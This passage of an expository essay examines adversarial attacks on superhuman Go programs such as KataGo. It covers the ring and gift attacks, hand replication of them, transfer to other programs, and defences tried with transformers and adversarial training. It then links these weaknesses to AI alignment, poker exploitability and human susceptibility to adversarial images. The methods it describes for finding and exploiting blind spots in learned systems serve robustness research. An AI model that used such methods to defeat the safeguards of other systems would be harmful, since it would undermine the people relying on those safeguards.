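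Strange play alone was not enough to beat KataGo reliably. The researchers wrote simple programs that played at random, filled the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves. The best of these won 45% of games when KataGo played Black and did not search ahead, largely because White gets extra points for moving second. None worked well once KataGo searched with at least 4 visits per move.

Even when the adversary played a person, its search used KataGo's network to predict the person's replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped it much, because the attack also transferred poorly to some older versions of KataGo. But they did not train an adversary against a person, so their results don't rule out a comparable weakness in people.

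### Copying the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was run by someone outside the team and was the strongest program on the Go server KGS at the time. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

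He built a small group, let the program surround it, and then surrounded the program's ring from outside. He had to complete the trap before the program defended itself, while holding enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, he played in the corners to distract the program. He thought a human opponent would have found the trap "easy to spot". In one game against KataGo, he had his inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

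Pelrine also won after giving JBXKata005 head starts of 3, 5 and 9 stones, which the weaker player in a handicap game places before the other side's first move. Wang and colleagues write that a professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to any opponent, human or machine.

Headlines calling Pelrine a "human amateur" can mislead, because he was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. The adversary played like a beginner in normal games, but a person needs considerable skill to carry out its plan by hand. Pelrine could adapt the plan to new games, so his wins show that the attack is a general strategy and not a memorized series of moves.

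### Transfer to other programs

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against another program, ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits and ELF OpenGo 80,000. These win rates are high for a player at beginner's level, since even the best human players almost never beat these programs. But they are far below the adversary's win rates against KataGo, and by themselves would be modest evidence of a shared weakness.

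The main evidence came from direct tests. Wu gave Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo positions with large rings, and reported in a LessWrong discussion that they all misjudged these as badly as KataGo did. He thinks the adversary did worse against the other programs mainly because it had trained to exploit KataGo. The adversary's search also kept predicting KataGo's moves during those games. Besides Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero, other people used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

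An attacker can therefore study a freely available program and use what they learn against one they can't inspect. The attacks on DeepSpeech failed even against near-copies of that recognizer, but a Go player can adjust the plan after each move and doesn't need the program to make exactly the same mistake every time.

### Two related attacks

According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues worked on a similar attack at about the same time. They also trained an adversary that used its opponent's network in its search, but their target was a private replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

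This victim's strength is uncertain because it had never played KataGo or a person. Wang and colleagues compared it with three other players through chains of earlier results, and their estimates ranged from one of the top 300 human players to slightly better than Lee Sedol. The attack on KataGo is therefore the clearer test of whether superhuman programs are vulnerable. But both programs lost despite having unrelated code, which suggests that the weakness comes from their shared training method rather than a programming error.

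Lan and colleagues used a different threat model. They added two moves to the game record that KataGo's network receives, chosen to make KataGo play badly next. The moves hardly changed the chance of winning that KataGo estimated with 800 visits, but they could cause mistakes when it used 50 or fewer.

This resembles an attack on a picture, where the input changes but the correct answer should stay the same. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record may imply that KataGo has just chosen a bad move, a situation it would rarely see in training. They also point out that an attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move could simply force it to resign. Gleave makes a similar criticism of attacks that edit an Atari player's screen. The check that the changes were harmless also relied on KataGo itself, run with more search, and the cyclic attack shows that such evaluations can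 be badly wrong.

### How superhuman was KataGo?

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength against humans by comparing it with another program, ELF OpenGo. Using 80,000 visits, ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, so they assumed it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. They then used games between programs to compare KataGo with ELF OpenGo, and to work out how much each increase in search improved KataGo's play. They concluded that KataGo without search is about as strong as a weak professional, and that it is better than any human with about 128 visits or more.

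The calculation assumes that results between some players predict results between others, and the cyclic adversary's results don't fit that assumption. The calculation is still a reasonable guide to ordinary games, where players don't try to build rings, but it can't show that no person could beat KataGo.

A 2023 LessWrong post argued that the attack should change how people use the word "superhuman". The author first described Go as "un-solved" in the title, then changed the title to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Part of the dispute was about the word "solved", which in game theory means that the result of perfect play is known, and nobody had worked that out for Go.

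Another disagreement was about whether people had really beaten KataGo. One commenter objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, using 7% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that winning at the board is what matters. The commenter then imagined someone finding a way to beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times, and said it would be unclear who deserved the credit.

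The author thought that such a search would find weaknesses in Carlsen's play, but only ones that another top grandmaster could exploit. This seems the better argument about the cyclic attack. Any strong player probably has weaknesses that a long search could find, but it is much less likely that a player who otherwise loses to beginners could exploit them in 97% of games. Nobody can run such a search on Carlsen, so the comparison relies on intuition.

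The two sides were partly using "superhuman" in different senses. KataGo plays ordinary games better than any person, so its average-case performance can be called superhuman. But its worst-case performance can still be poor, because some opponents can reliably lead it into mistakes a novice would avoid.

A match in July 2026 measured KataGo's strength in ordinary play more directly. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, Shin had five hours plus a final period of 30 seconds in the deciding game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. The two stones gave Shin an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning before KataGo's first move.

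Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves, and won the third by 11.5 points. The Korean journalist 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that the second game made Shin the first professional to beat the strongest current KataGo in an official game.

These wins don't appear to have involved an adversarial attack. 观察者网 describes a calm third game in which Shin avoided fights and secured territory, as planned before the match. At move 80 Shin attacked, gained control of a large area from the top of the board to the centre, and then protected the lead. The report mentions no attempt to trap a ring.

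Shin needed a head start and much more time, so the match doesn't show that people have caught up with KataGo. It suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human was around two stones under these conditions. Even this result was a surprise, because KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly with the same handicap. Knowing the weakness had let Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, beat a version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

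The cyclic attack is the strongest evidence so far against the capability version of the narrow reading. KataGo was far better at Go than the opponent that beat it, whereas the robots' falls could be blamed on poor balance. A defender can still argue that a more general system would detect such a trap, since KataGo only plays Go. The input version can hardly explain the failure, because the attacker changed the board only through legal, visible moves. Testing the architecture version would require a Go program with a different kind of network, because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks.

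## Why KataGo fails, and whether convolutional networks are to blame

KataGo has a convolutional network, so it processes a Go board much as an image classifier processes a picture, by sliding small filters across a 19-by-19 grid. The cyclic attack uses legal moves instead of altered pixels, but KataGo's weakness could still come from the network design it shares with image classifiers. The architecture version of the narrow reading would predict this. David Wu, who created KataGo, worked out in some detail how convolution could lead to the mistake that the attack exploits.

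### How a network could miscount a ring

Go players need to know how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group has, because a group with few liberties is easy to capture. An ordinary program can count them exactly by following the group's stones and marking each empty point it has counted. A neural network must learn a method from its games, and convolution restricts the methods it can learn. In each layer, the numbers for a point depend only on the previous layer's numbers for that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves one step per layer and needs dozens of layers to travel around a large group.

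In 2023 Wu suggested that training under this restriction easily settles on a method that passes partial counts along the group. Each stone takes the count arriving from one side, adds the liberties next to itself and passes the sum to the other side. This works for groups shaped like a line or a tree. Suppose stones A, B and C stand in a row in open space. Of their eight liberties, three are next to A, two next to B and three next to C. B receives a count of 3 from each side, adds its own 2 and gets 8. C receives a count of 5 from B, adds its own 3 and also gets 8.

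In a ring, information about the same liberties reaches a stone from both sides. The smallest possible ring has eight black stones around one empty point, labelled here A to H clockwise from a corner. Suppose White has filled all the points around the ring except four, one next to each of the corner stones A, C, E and G. The empty point in the middle is a fifth liberty, but this example leaves it out to keep the sum simple.

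After seven layers, the two counts reaching A from opposite directions have each passed through all seven other stones, and each stands at 3. With A's own liberty, the total is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, although the correct answer is 4. One layer later, both counts have gone all the way round and include A's own liberty too, so the total is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. After 16 layers it is 17.

If a white stone replaces D, the ring has a gap. A receives a count of 1 from the side with B and C, and a count of 2 from the side with E, F, G and H. Adding A's own liberty gives the correct total of 4. The total stays at 4 however many layers follow, because the counts can't cross the gap.

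Such an error matters most when two groups are racing to capture each other, since the group with fewer liberties usually loses. If the white group in the race has six liberties, Black's ring is in serious danger, but a player who thinks the ring has nine or 17 liberties would consider it safe. This would explain why KataGo remains almost certain of winning until just before it loses the ring.

KataGo would have no trouble with a ring as small as this one. Wu points out that a few layers are enough to cover it, and that rings around a single eye appear constantly in ordinary games. The problem arises with large rings, because counting their liberties correctly would require the network to track where each count came from, which takes up more of its capacity and is harder to learn.

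### The evidence for Wu's explanation

Wu's best evidence that the closed ring caused the error came from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. Someone had objected that miscounting could not fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu responded by changing the positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, while the group inside stayed surrounded. KataGo then judged them correctly. The result was the same whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

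Large rings are also very rare, appearing in fewer than 0.1% of games by Wu's estimate, which excludes rings that are safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A counting method that fails only on large rings therefore works in almost every game, so training does little to correct it. Once a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started from ring positions, its evaluation of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

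Distance across the board also seems to matter. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page includes a specially trained network with only six blocks of layers. According to the page, this is too few to cover the whole board at once, so the network may be unusually weak when very large groups are racing to capture each other, a situation in which Go networks in general are already weak.

None of this shows that convolution is responsible. Editing the ring identifies what KataGo gets wrong, but a network of another design might make the same mistake. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge rings as badly as KataGo, and all use convolution, but they also all learned by self-play with the same kind of search. Apparently no one has found the faulty counting method inside a network either. One group studied a problem related to liberty counting but made little progress.

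KataGo's network is also less local than Wu's explanation suggests. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu recalls that one of his first improvements on AlphaZero's design was to let a single layer combine information from the whole board, which made the network much stronger. His explanation could still be right, because a summary of the whole board would not by itself show which liberties the network had already counted.

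Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and the scarcity of rings together were the main reason for the failure. He did not know whether a transformer would do better. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the research team's 2023 article about the attack, suspected finer details of convolution, such as how far the filter moves at each step or how the network treats the edges of the grid. Similar details had caused checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images. The team replied that they were considering a version of KataGo with a vision transformer, which would show more clearly whether convolution was to blame.

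### A Go program without convolution

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a program in much the same way as KataGo but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides its input into pieces and, in each layer, calculates how much each piece should draw on every other piece, so stones on opposite sides of the board can affect each other within a single layer.

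The network had 16 layers, and its training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics card. It learned only from games that transformer programs had played against themselves, so it could not have picked up the weakness by imitating people or convolutional programs. Some earlier Go transformers could have, because they had learned from those players' games.

The vision transformer was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker for the same amount of computation. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, it still reached a rating of 3,877 in games against KataGo when using 32,768 visits, about level with the best professionals. With twice as many visits, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

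The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer was well below full strength at that setting, but even a few wins are surprising for an adversary that plays like a beginner. The win rate is close to the 3.5% it had achieved against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer, and it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

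The retrained adversary tends to fill most of the board and to build small groups inside the ring. In one game, the transformer completed its ring on move 248 and captured the group inside it seven moves later. The adversary then started another group in the same space. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it on move 335. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer with a ring attack. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

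Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would be free of it.

The experiment is strong evidence that a Go program can have this weakness without convolution, but weaker evidence that convolution plays no part in KataGo's case, because two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer can also learn to pass counts from stone to stone, though its design doesn't force it to. The original adversary won a few games against the transformer, which suggests that the two programs' mistakes overlap, but it needed retraining before it could win reliably.

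Vision transformers are designed for images, but engineers adapted them from transformers for language, mainly by treating each patch of an image like a word. If convolutional networks and vision transformers share the defect, there is little reason to shift the blame from convolution to image networks in general and call it a defect of vision.

Wu's explanations also changed. After the transformer results, he called the attack on the transformer another ring attack and attributed the failure to how rarely rings appear in self-play. In the Go Magic interview, he said people are not entirely sure why neural networks tend to make this mistake.

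### A network that combines both designs

Convolution may still make the problem worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a ten-block convolutional network with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks, using 24 games from the research on the cyclic adversary. The convolutional network had what the paper calls an attack probability of 70.44%, compared with 23.91% for the hybrid. The hybrid's average squared error in judging rings was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network.

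The hybrid was better at judging ladders, another pattern that stretches across the board. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag, and the outcome can depend on a stone in the far corner. The convolutional network judged 59.15% of ladders correctly and the hybrid 80.01%. One would expect this difference if convolution makes it harder to learn about distant parts of the board.

However, the hybrid was also the better player overall. It won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network, so some of its robustness may come from greater skill. The test on rings also used existing games, and an adversary trained against the hybrid would probably have done better. Tseng and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of this work, describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

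Results for image classifiers are similarly mixed. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies in which vision transformers were modestly more robust than convolutional networks, and several others that dispute this. One found that transformers were more vulnerable to attacks that alter a small patch of the picture. In both image recognition and Go, network design seems to affect how easily an attacker succeeds and which attacks work.

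### What training on rings shows about the cause

Adding ring positions to KataGo's training did not solve the problem, which suggests that KataGo didn't fail only because rings were rare. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written ring positions, and they later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks were robust against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues could still beat them by training new adversaries.

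They also trained KataGo against a series of adversaries. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then retrained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games in this experiment were against an adversary, and the rest were self-play. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against the defended networks.

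| Network attacked | Attack | Network's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long, thin ring | 4,096 | 4% |

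The adversary that used the long, thin ring was not part of the nine rounds. The researchers began its training from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, but it still learned a ring attack. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it attacked.

Training on rings helped. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of its games even with 10 million visits, while the network from the nine rounds lost 42% with 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team, notes that finding the new attacks generally took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo, except when KataGo searched little. At 256 visits, the adversary with the long, thin ring was winning over 60% of games after 500 V100 GPU-days, less computation than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended program.

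The rings in these attacks differ in size and position, and especially in the shape of the group inside. People find the differences subtle and can defend against all the attacks about equally well. KataGo learned to handle each kind of ring it trained on, but this did not prepare it well for the next kind. It had apparently learned many separate cases rather than the general idea that a group forming a ring needs a different count.

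A commenter had predicted something like this in 2023, assuming that convolutional networks cannot recognize rings in general. The commenter thought such a network might learn to be wary of rings in one corner of the board, then forget this while learning about the next corner, so the attacker could return to the first. As predicted, the network learned about rings piece by piece over the nine rounds. But the results do not support the prediction of forgetting, because each new version of KataGo usually still beat all the earlier adversaries when it used at least 16 visits. However, its training data still included games from those earlier rounds.

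The rarity of rings explains why KataGo had not learned about them at first, but not why it still made mistakes after so much practice. Wu attributes these mistakes to the enormous variety of ring positions. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group can have any number of liberties, some of them shared. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what a network learns from them does not carry over well to rings.

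Miscounted liberties may not be the only mistake. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb about eyes that also fails for rings. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. Players usually judge this from the four points diagonal to the eye, and call it false if the opponent controls at least two of them. In a ring, the stones on either side of the eye are also connected through the rest of the ring, so the opponent can't separate them. Two eyes that look false can then keep the whole group alive, a shape that players call a two-headed dragon. Any network could learn this rule of thumb, convolutional or not, because it works in most ordinary games.

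People also often get the two-headed dragon wrong the first time they see it. But Wu says they usually understand the idea quickly once someone explains it, while a network seems to need examples of almost every variation.

### The gift attack

The gift attack also beats the December 2023 network, but without using rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two of its stones and then needs to capture one stone in return. The adversary has arranged the stones so that this recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which a rule called superko forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then becomes alive, and KataGo usually loses the game. Training this adversary took only 6% of the computation used to train the network it attacked.

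KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving the two stones away. Wu found that the network's predictions for such positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. He guesses that the network generalized too far. Similar shapes appear reasonably often in real games, where the stones were played in a different order and the rule doesn't matter, so treating the shape as harmless is nearly always right.

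The gift attack takes only two or three moves, so counts circulating around a large ring can't explain it. It also lost much of its effect when KataGo searched longer, whereas more search helps less against the ring attack. Both attacks exploit a habit that works in almost every game, so ordinary training rarely penalizes it.

### Self-play and deep learning

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues are left with two possible causes, AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general. They think self-play is a likely cause because a program that plays only against itself can share a blind spot with its opponent, as the simulated robots seem to have done.

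One of the transformer's games against professionals offers some support for this. The transformer lost to Li after going wrong in the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening and a known weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had corrected the weakness by adding positions to its training by hand, but the transformer's training did not include those positions. The transformer won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. Programs with different kinds of network but the same kind of training therefore shared at least two unusual weaknesses.

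Self-play can't be the whole explanation, though. Ju and colleagues trained both of their large Go networks on a million games between strong human players, to avoid the computation that self-play requires. The convolutional one still had an attack probability of 70.44%. People rarely make large rings either, so a network trained on their games has few examples to learn from. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that self-play matters mainly because it produces so few rings.

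Methods that search more deliberately for rare strategies might do better. Tseng and colleagues mention policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains new ones to beat them, and DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego whose training aims at a Nash equilibrium. They suggest that such methods might discover the ring attack automatically and train the weakness away, but did not test this. They also suggest that instead of keeping the program frozen, it could be allowed to update while an attacker learns to exploit it. That might make the program safer in practice, but it would reveal less about why the weakness arises.

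It is harder to test whether deep learning itself is to blame, because the strongest Go programs all use deep networks, so there is no equally strong program of another kind to compare them with. Networks can learn about rare positions with enough training on them. Wu's example is a famous problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection. One side has more than a dozen stones that the other could capture at any time, but capturing them too early loses the larger fight. A network trained on normal games is, in Wu's words, "basically hopeless" at it. He trained one from that starting position for a week, and about halfway through it was finding moves that human analysts had missed.

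Judging a single position correctly is much easier than judging every possible ring, however. The Go Magic interview makes it fairly clear that the difficulty lies in generalizing from some rings to others, which Wu thinks people do better than current networks. This supports the broad reading to some extent. KataGo's designers wanted it to judge whether groups were safe, but training instead produced methods that worked for the groups that usually appear. Wallace and colleagues found a similar shortcut in text models that relied on single words, and could trace it to the training data. But KataGo's method is still a guess, based on its behaviour and the rarity of rings.

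### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo has continued to change since these experiments. Its training log records a larger, 28-block network in May 2024, another strong network of that size in March 2026, and a 40-block network in April 2026, which the project then began using for self-play. In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he still considers the problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make networks handle such positions reliably.

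In mid-2026 KataGo also released networks based on transformers. The release notes, as quoted by a user, describe transformers as generally much stronger than the previous design for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis based on KataGo, switched to the strongest of the new networks and reported better analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is a large improvement on the 2024 transformer, which was weaker than a convolutional network using the same amount of computation.

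Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks on ring positions. Better reading of complicated fights might help them against some rings, but testing their robustness would require training a new adversary against them. If that adversary won easily, it would be much harder to argue that the transformer of 2024 failed only because it was too weak. If it lost, the new networks' robustness might come from their design or from the ring positions added to their training over the years. Separating the two would require training a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games.

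## From attacks in many domains to claims about misalignment

KataGo's trouble with rings matters outside Go only if other AI systems have similar weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Gleave and others at FAR.AI, argues that they do, and that this threatens AI alignment, the effort to build systems that pursue the aims their designers intended. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises a similar worry, starting from image classifiers. The argument depends on four premises, though neither essay lists them. First, the attacks must be cases of one phenomenon. Second, lack of ability must not explain them. Third, people must not share the weakness, since otherwise every intelligent system might have it, including those with good aims. Fourth, vulnerability to attack must somehow lead to systems with the wrong aims.

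### One phenomenon or several?

Researchers at FAR.AI list successful attacks on image classifiers, language models, robot policies, Go programs and systems that analyse networks of linked items. They add that every defence has either been broken or not yet been seriously tested.

These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. Most of the attacked systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and all the Go programs learned by self-play with the same kind of search. If the shared training causes the weakness, each new case adds little to the evidence from earlier ones. Gleave said on AXRP that he suspected many self-play steps only teach an agent to exploit "some silly bug" in its current opponent. The old spam filters and the speech recognizer Sphinx are more independent cases, but they were much weaker systems.

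The word "adversarial" covers noise that people can hardly notice, a distracting sentence and a series of legal Go moves. In each case an attacker searched for an input that made a system fail, but the failures may have different causes. The attacks on DeepSpeech probably exploited accidental features of a single training run, whereas the ring attack worked on several Go programs and the trigger words for SNLI came from patterns in the data.

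*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a toy experiment by Gilmer and others that suggests how such different failures could be related. They trained a network to tell whether a point with many coordinates was on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes in 10 million tests. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes it lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so a search could find points that the network assigned to the wrong sphere. This result doesn't depend on the inputs being images. When a system has many inputs, its errors can be too rare for random testing to find but still easy for an attacker to find.

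*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical claim by Ford and others that if a classifier with many inputs makes any mistakes on noisy or naturally varied inputs, it will also have adversarial examples. The claim applies to people as well as machines. This makes it more plausible that the weakness is general, but it also means that an adversarial example may show only that a system is slightly imperfect, and not that it has learned something other than its task. KataGo's mistake looks different, because it misjudged a whole class of positions in the same way.

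### Systems that may resist attack

Learned systems that withstood a serious attack would count against the broad reading. Unbeatable programs already exist for simple games. FAR.AI points out that a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by examining every possible continuation. Its researchers also would not be surprised if somebody built a poker program that limited its losses against any opponent.

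According to Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, the program Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015 after more than 900 processor-years of computing. The rules of this game fix the size of each bet, which leaves about 10¹⁴ decision points. That is few enough for researchers to calculate how much the strongest possible opponent would win against Cepheus, so they did not have to infer its robustness from failed attacks.

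In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of their chips, and the competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The best programs of 2016 solved a simplified game instead. Their designers grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes and approximated a Nash equilibrium of what was left. Lisý and Bowling attacked several of these programs with a method called local best response. The attacker can ask the program how likely it would be to take each action with each possible hand. After every action, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. The attacker then chooses the action with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. For a bet of a chips, the expected gain is

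U(a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(d + a)],

where P is the number of chips in the pot, f is the probability that the program folds, w is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not fold, and d is what the attacker must add to match the program's last bet.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the pot holds 10 chips, the attacker faces no bet, and the attacker's hand would win 40% of the time. Not betting wins an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. If the program would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 10, and the attacker would beat 25% of the rest, betting wins an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the attacker does better by bluffing.

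Poker researchers measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. In the 2016 competition, the winner of each match between the top three programs gained less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Local best response won several big blinds per hand from the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, which included the second- and third-placed ones. Every program they tested would have been much less exploitable if it had folded every hand, which loses 0.75 big blinds per hand.

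Aiming for an equilibrium did not protect programs that solved only a simplified game. Most of their weakness came from grouping hands together, a shortcut the designers had chosen. The result shows that the problem also affects systems without deep learning, but it does not reveal a hidden difference between what training produced and what the designers wanted.

Nobody had tested two stronger systems this way when FAR.AI published its essay. DeepNash plays Stratego at a human expert level, and the essay describes its training as more principled than self-play. AlphaStar reached expert level at the video game StarCraft by training against a population of different agents. Neither system had been openly released, so outsiders could not easily attack them. Gleave expected population training to be "a bit more robust", because an agent that meets many opponents is less likely to share a blind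 spot with all of them.

FAR.AI also proposed attacking Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained like AlphaZero. FAR.AI's researchers expected chess to be harder to attack than Go, because a program can play superhuman chess with only search and hand-written rules.

A defence may remain unbroken only because no competent attacker has tried to break it. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defence for image classifiers that had appeared at a leading security conference. The defended classifier labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the published code, the classifier's accuracy rose to 100% on the sample tested, although an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and the accuracy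 fell to 5%.

### Is it only incompetence?

FAR.AI raises the main objection to its own argument, which is that current systems may provide only "a facsimile of intelligence" and do surprisingly well despite their obvious flaws. On this view, transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, is probably decades away, and many of these weaknesses will disappear once systems are truly intelligent. The researchers found this plausible in 2023 but were deeply uncertain. AI has since advanced quickly enough to make "decades" look too long, but that progress doesn't show whether more intelligent systems will be robust.

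They reply with evidence from Go, which they chose because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Resisting an opponent is the whole purpose of a Go program, while for most AI systems it is one requirement among many. KataGo also searches ahead, and with unlimited search it would play perfectly. It still lost to an adversary that beginners could beat.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a system to become robust as soon as it outperforms people. It is a weaker reply to those who call such a system a facsimile, because they can say that KataGo never understood Go, however many games it won. But if they treat every successful attack as proof that the victim was not truly intelligent, no evidence could count against their view, so they would need a test of understanding that does not depend on the attack. One candidate is whether a system can apply an idea to new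 cases after seeing a few examples. According to Wu, people can usually do this with the two-headed dragon, but KataGo's networks do not.

On AXRP, Gleave gave an extreme example of how a highly skilled system can lack robustness. A perfect player is given an extra component that makes it resign whenever it recognizes one particular opponent. It still plays perfectly against everyone else but loses to that opponent, however weak. Nobody trains systems this way, but Gleave thought self-play might have a slightly similar effect by leaving small regions where an agent plays badly.

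There is also some evidence that making a model more robust reduces its accuracy. FAR.AI notes that in 2022 the best image classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness labelled 84% of ordinary pictures correctly, a level that classifiers without a guarantee had reached four years earlier. If developers have to give up accuracy to gain robustness, the most capable systems at any time may be among the easier ones to attack. But this tradeoff may not be fixed. Training on more data often improves robustness, and some newer methods have reduced the loss of accuracy.

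### Do people have the same weakness?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if the term "adversarial examples" covered only inputs that do not fool people, people could not have any. They instead looked for small changes to a picture that made people label it differently from how people had labeled the original.

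Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues built their attacks on ten convolutional networks and relied on them transferring to people. They added a layer to each network that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. They altered pictures of cats until the networks classified them as dogs, and the reverse, and did the same with spiders and snakes and with broccoli and cabbage. Each pixel changed by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. People could see the changes but were generally not misled by them when they had enough time to look. The 38 subjects saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and then chose between the two labels.

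Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. The added noise alone could have caused this, so Elsayed and colleagues also made control pictures by turning each pattern of changes upside down before adding it. The controls had the same amount of noise but hardly affected the networks, and 22 of the 35 people did worse on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. In another test, the picture belonged to neither class. When people saw an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, they chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

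Veerabadran and colleagues give effect sizes for what appears to be the same experiment, with matching numbers of people in each group. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial pictures than for controls. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, was 0.66, a medium-sized effect. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports the loss of accuracy as about 10%. When other people sorted cats and dogs with no time limit, they were wrong on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls, an effect size of 0.45. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the changes may have caused some of the errors by covering up useful details.

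Their later experiments used smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. About 100 people in each condition saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if both showed an omelette. Their choices matched the networks' 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, with changes of only 2 brightness levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time (an effect size of 0.18), while a network that had not been used to build the pictures made it 85.3% of the time.

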